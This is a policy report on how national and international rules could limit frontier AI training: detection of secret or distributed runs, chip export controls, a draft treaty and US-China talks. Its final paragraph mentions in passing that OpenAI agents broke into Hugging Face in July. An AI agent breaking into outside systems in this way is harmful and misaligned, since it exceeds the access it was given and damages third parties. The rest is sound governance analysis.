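The secret run would be easiest to find today, when it would need the most hardware. If better methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds every year, the company could train an equally capable model in 90 days with about 53,000 chips after one year, 18,000 after two and 6,000 after three. Those 6,000 chips would draw around 8 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. Faster chips would further reduce the number of chips needed.

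Lowering the legal threshold would keep such training runs illegal but would not make them easier to detect. Inspectors would have to monitor hundreds of ordinary data centres instead of a few enormous ones.

Distributed training creates a different problem. Normally the chips in a run exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and developers put them close together. Newer methods let each site run many steps before sharing results with the others. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines across three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/8,000 of the imaginary company's run, so it does not show that the method works for frontier models. But if the method worked at that scale, the company could divide its 160,000 chips among 20 sites, each drawing about 11 megawatts.

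Training is also becoming harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for a training program to score. Someone monitoring the chips from outside may see little difference between this and serving customers.

A distributed run would still leave traces. Someone has to buy the chips, write the software and pay the electricity bills, and the sites have to exchange data regularly. As large data centres become a less reliable sign of a violation, regulators will depend more on financial records, access to companies' internal systems and employees willing to talk. Regulators can reach these sources most easily in their own country. If the company put half of its 20 sites abroad, American inspectors would have no right to enter them without the host government's consent.

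## Whether one country's rule works if others keep building

One objection to any national rule is that restricted developers may move abroad or a foreign rival may overtake them, so the world may be no safer. Suppose, hypothetically, that a law cuts the chance of a catastrophe caused by domestic developers from 10% to 5%. If it also raises the chance of one caused by foreign developers from 5% to 8%, the total risk still falls, but if it raises that chance to 12%, the total risk increases.

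How well one country's rule would work while others keep building depends on whether companies would move abroad, how much China would gain, and what people could do with models whose weights are already public.

### Whether companies would move

The imaginary company would need a new site with room for 160,000 chips and 225 megawatts of power. It could probably find one in a friendly country, given time, but American law would still apply to the chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The company could build in Malaysia without a licence while its headquarters stayed in the United States, but it would lose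 the exemption if it moved them to Singapore to escape American law.

Weights are easier to move. The same rule removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration introduced that control in January 2025, but nobody enforced it. The Commerce Department could still send an order to an individual company, as it did to Anthropic in June.

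No leading developer seems to have changed countries to avoid an AI safety law. This is only weak evidence that developers would stay under a strict law, because no country has passed one strict enough to make leaving worthwhile. A 60-day waiting period would hardly justify moving, but a permanent ban with prison sentences might, especially for researchers, who can move much more easily than data centres.

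### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead measure different things. Epoch AI compares models by their scores on an index that combines many tests, in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) and *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025). The AI Futures Project offers its own judgement, as do Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that expects a superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic.

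| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | How long Chinese models took to match American scores |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | The current gap in raw capability |
| AI Futures Project | About a year | How long China would need to catch up if American developers stopped |
| Scher and colleagues | Around 6 months | How much time an American pause would buy before a Chinese company caught up |
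| Epoch AI | About 3 months on average | How long open-weight models took to match the best closed ones |

The open-weight lag can be shorter than the Chinese one because American companies have published weights too. But that figure is from 2025, and the gap was wide in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, gave Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest among open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The difference of about 12 points can't be converted directly into a lag in months.

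### Whether slowing the leader slows its followers

The AI Futures Project expects that if the United States stopped advancing its AI, China would need more time to catch up than its current lag, because the Project thinks much of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If China were six months behind and advanced half as fast without this help, it would need a year to catch up.

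The group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a foreign government's spies. If these companies raced to build a superhuman model, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States further ahead when the lead matters most. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

Others think losing any of the lead is dangerous. Amodei, who opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, would keep export controls while seeking coordination with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The plan to speed up again is also risky, because the government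 might notice China's progress too late, and a sudden sprint would abandon the safety rules just as models became most dangerous.

This dispute depends partly on facts that governments could collect. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate while American companies withheld their newest ones, distillation would matter less than the AI Futures Project believes. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a small test of this, but a poor one, because Chinese developers can still query older models. American companies could also report how often foreign customers appear to be distilling their models, and security agencies could report thefts of weights. A long American pause would be much harder to defend if most Chinese progress came from independent research, and easier to defend if China restrained its own developers.

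### Models that anyone can download

A country can forbid its own companies to publish model weights, but foreign companies can still publish theirs. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. Such a restriction might keep American businesses from using the models, but criminals and foreign laboratories would still have the weights.

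This is a serious problem for rules against AI-assisted hacking, because a downloaded model may already be good enough to do damage. It is less serious for now for rules against superintelligence, because nobody has published a superintelligence and turning an open model into something far more capable would normally take a lot more training. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using the models already available, but think governments can prevent large amounts of further training.

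### Legal tools beyond the border

A state can make foreign companies follow its rules as a condition of selling to its people. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before doing so. Few commercial developers would give up such a large market to avoid these duties. But the condition has no effect on a laboratory that builds a model for its own government and sells nothing in Europe.

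Controls on chips can affect even that laboratory. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments acting together could therefore restrict the supply to everyone else. AsiaOne reports that the best American chip China is allowed to buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China has ordered few of them while it develops its own. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in making chips.

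But Chinese companies can still gain access to restricted chips. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

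The November export rule is meant to close this route. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies from China, or other countries under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The limit applies to chips at one site or at linked sites. The rule also covers a foreign data centre that already has the chips and later starts renting them to a restricted company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators must find out who ultimately owns their customers.

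At the same 40% utilisation, 750 such chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is less than a quarter of the House bill's threshold and less than half a percent of the imaginary company's planned run. A Chinese company might be able to perform more operations by renting from several unlinked sites.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export. The department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority.

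These chip export controls aim to limit rivals' computing power and place no new safety duty on a developer in Texas or London. If Congress wanted to use them to support its own training limit, it could grant export licences only to data centres that enforced the same limit. That would partly answer the objection that developers would relocate, because a company that left the United States would still face the limit wherever it needed American chips.

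### A draft treaty to halt development

Export controls cannot bind the United States, and China probably would not accept a limit that applied only to it. The British and American ban bills would both have their governments seek an international agreement, and Scher and colleagues describe what one might contain.

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. The imaginary company's run would be 500 times that limit, and its last model was 50 times the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. Because many existing models exceed the main limit, the draft separately caps further training of them at 10^23 operations. Officials could exempt safer projects such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

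Chips would come under international supervision too. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site if necessary. A cluster of 16 could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors could use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared computing jobs to check what larger clusters were doing. Companies could keep using the chips to run existing models. New chips would be tracked from the factory, and exports to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused.

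The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues argue that if the operations needed to train a given model fall threefold each year, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which other powers could join later. They would begin with measures to build trust and openness and add stricter ones as political support grew. They might register chips in stages, starting with the largest data centres, though this would give cheats more time to hide smaller data centres.

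A country that discovered an illegal run would have to stop and report it. If a government kept breaking the agreement, or a country outside the agreement tried to build a superintelligence, members could respond with diplomacy and sanctions, then with other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording leaves room for sabotage or military force. The threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against China or the United States could start a war.

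### Whether the draft could work

The most obvious objection is that neither government wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede this, but think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and want an agreement drafted by then. They also admit that their plan would end the American lead, give up some benefits of AI and create powers that governments could abuse. But they argue that a few people in control of a superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom.

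Cheating is a harder problem. They believe that intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 chips, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. They would supplement the search with whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. The council approves special inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites unless the detailed inspection rules provided an exception.

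A country could also leave the agreement and race ahead with the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips but preferred to preserve their safe uses. They would instead let the council limit annual chip production. The AI Futures Project worries that a long pause would leave a lot of computing power ready for a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. Its plan for an international slowdown, *AI 2040*, proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computing capacity.

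The draft may also be growing less effective. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used finished models, which is more intrusive than monitoring training. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have built an automated research intern, which suggests that models are close to that point or have already passed it.

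### What the United States and China have agreed

Talks between the United States and China have been much more modest so far. In 2024 an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese officials treated it as a theoretical worry and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

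In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House announcement gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

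Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. A company could build a superintelligence without breaking that agreement.

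Neither the US nor China has announced any agreement to limit training, require approval for new models or admit the other's inspectors. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute over chips also remains unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be about as much as the relationship can currently support.

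Even the incident channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their leading AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had noticed the break-in and reported it.
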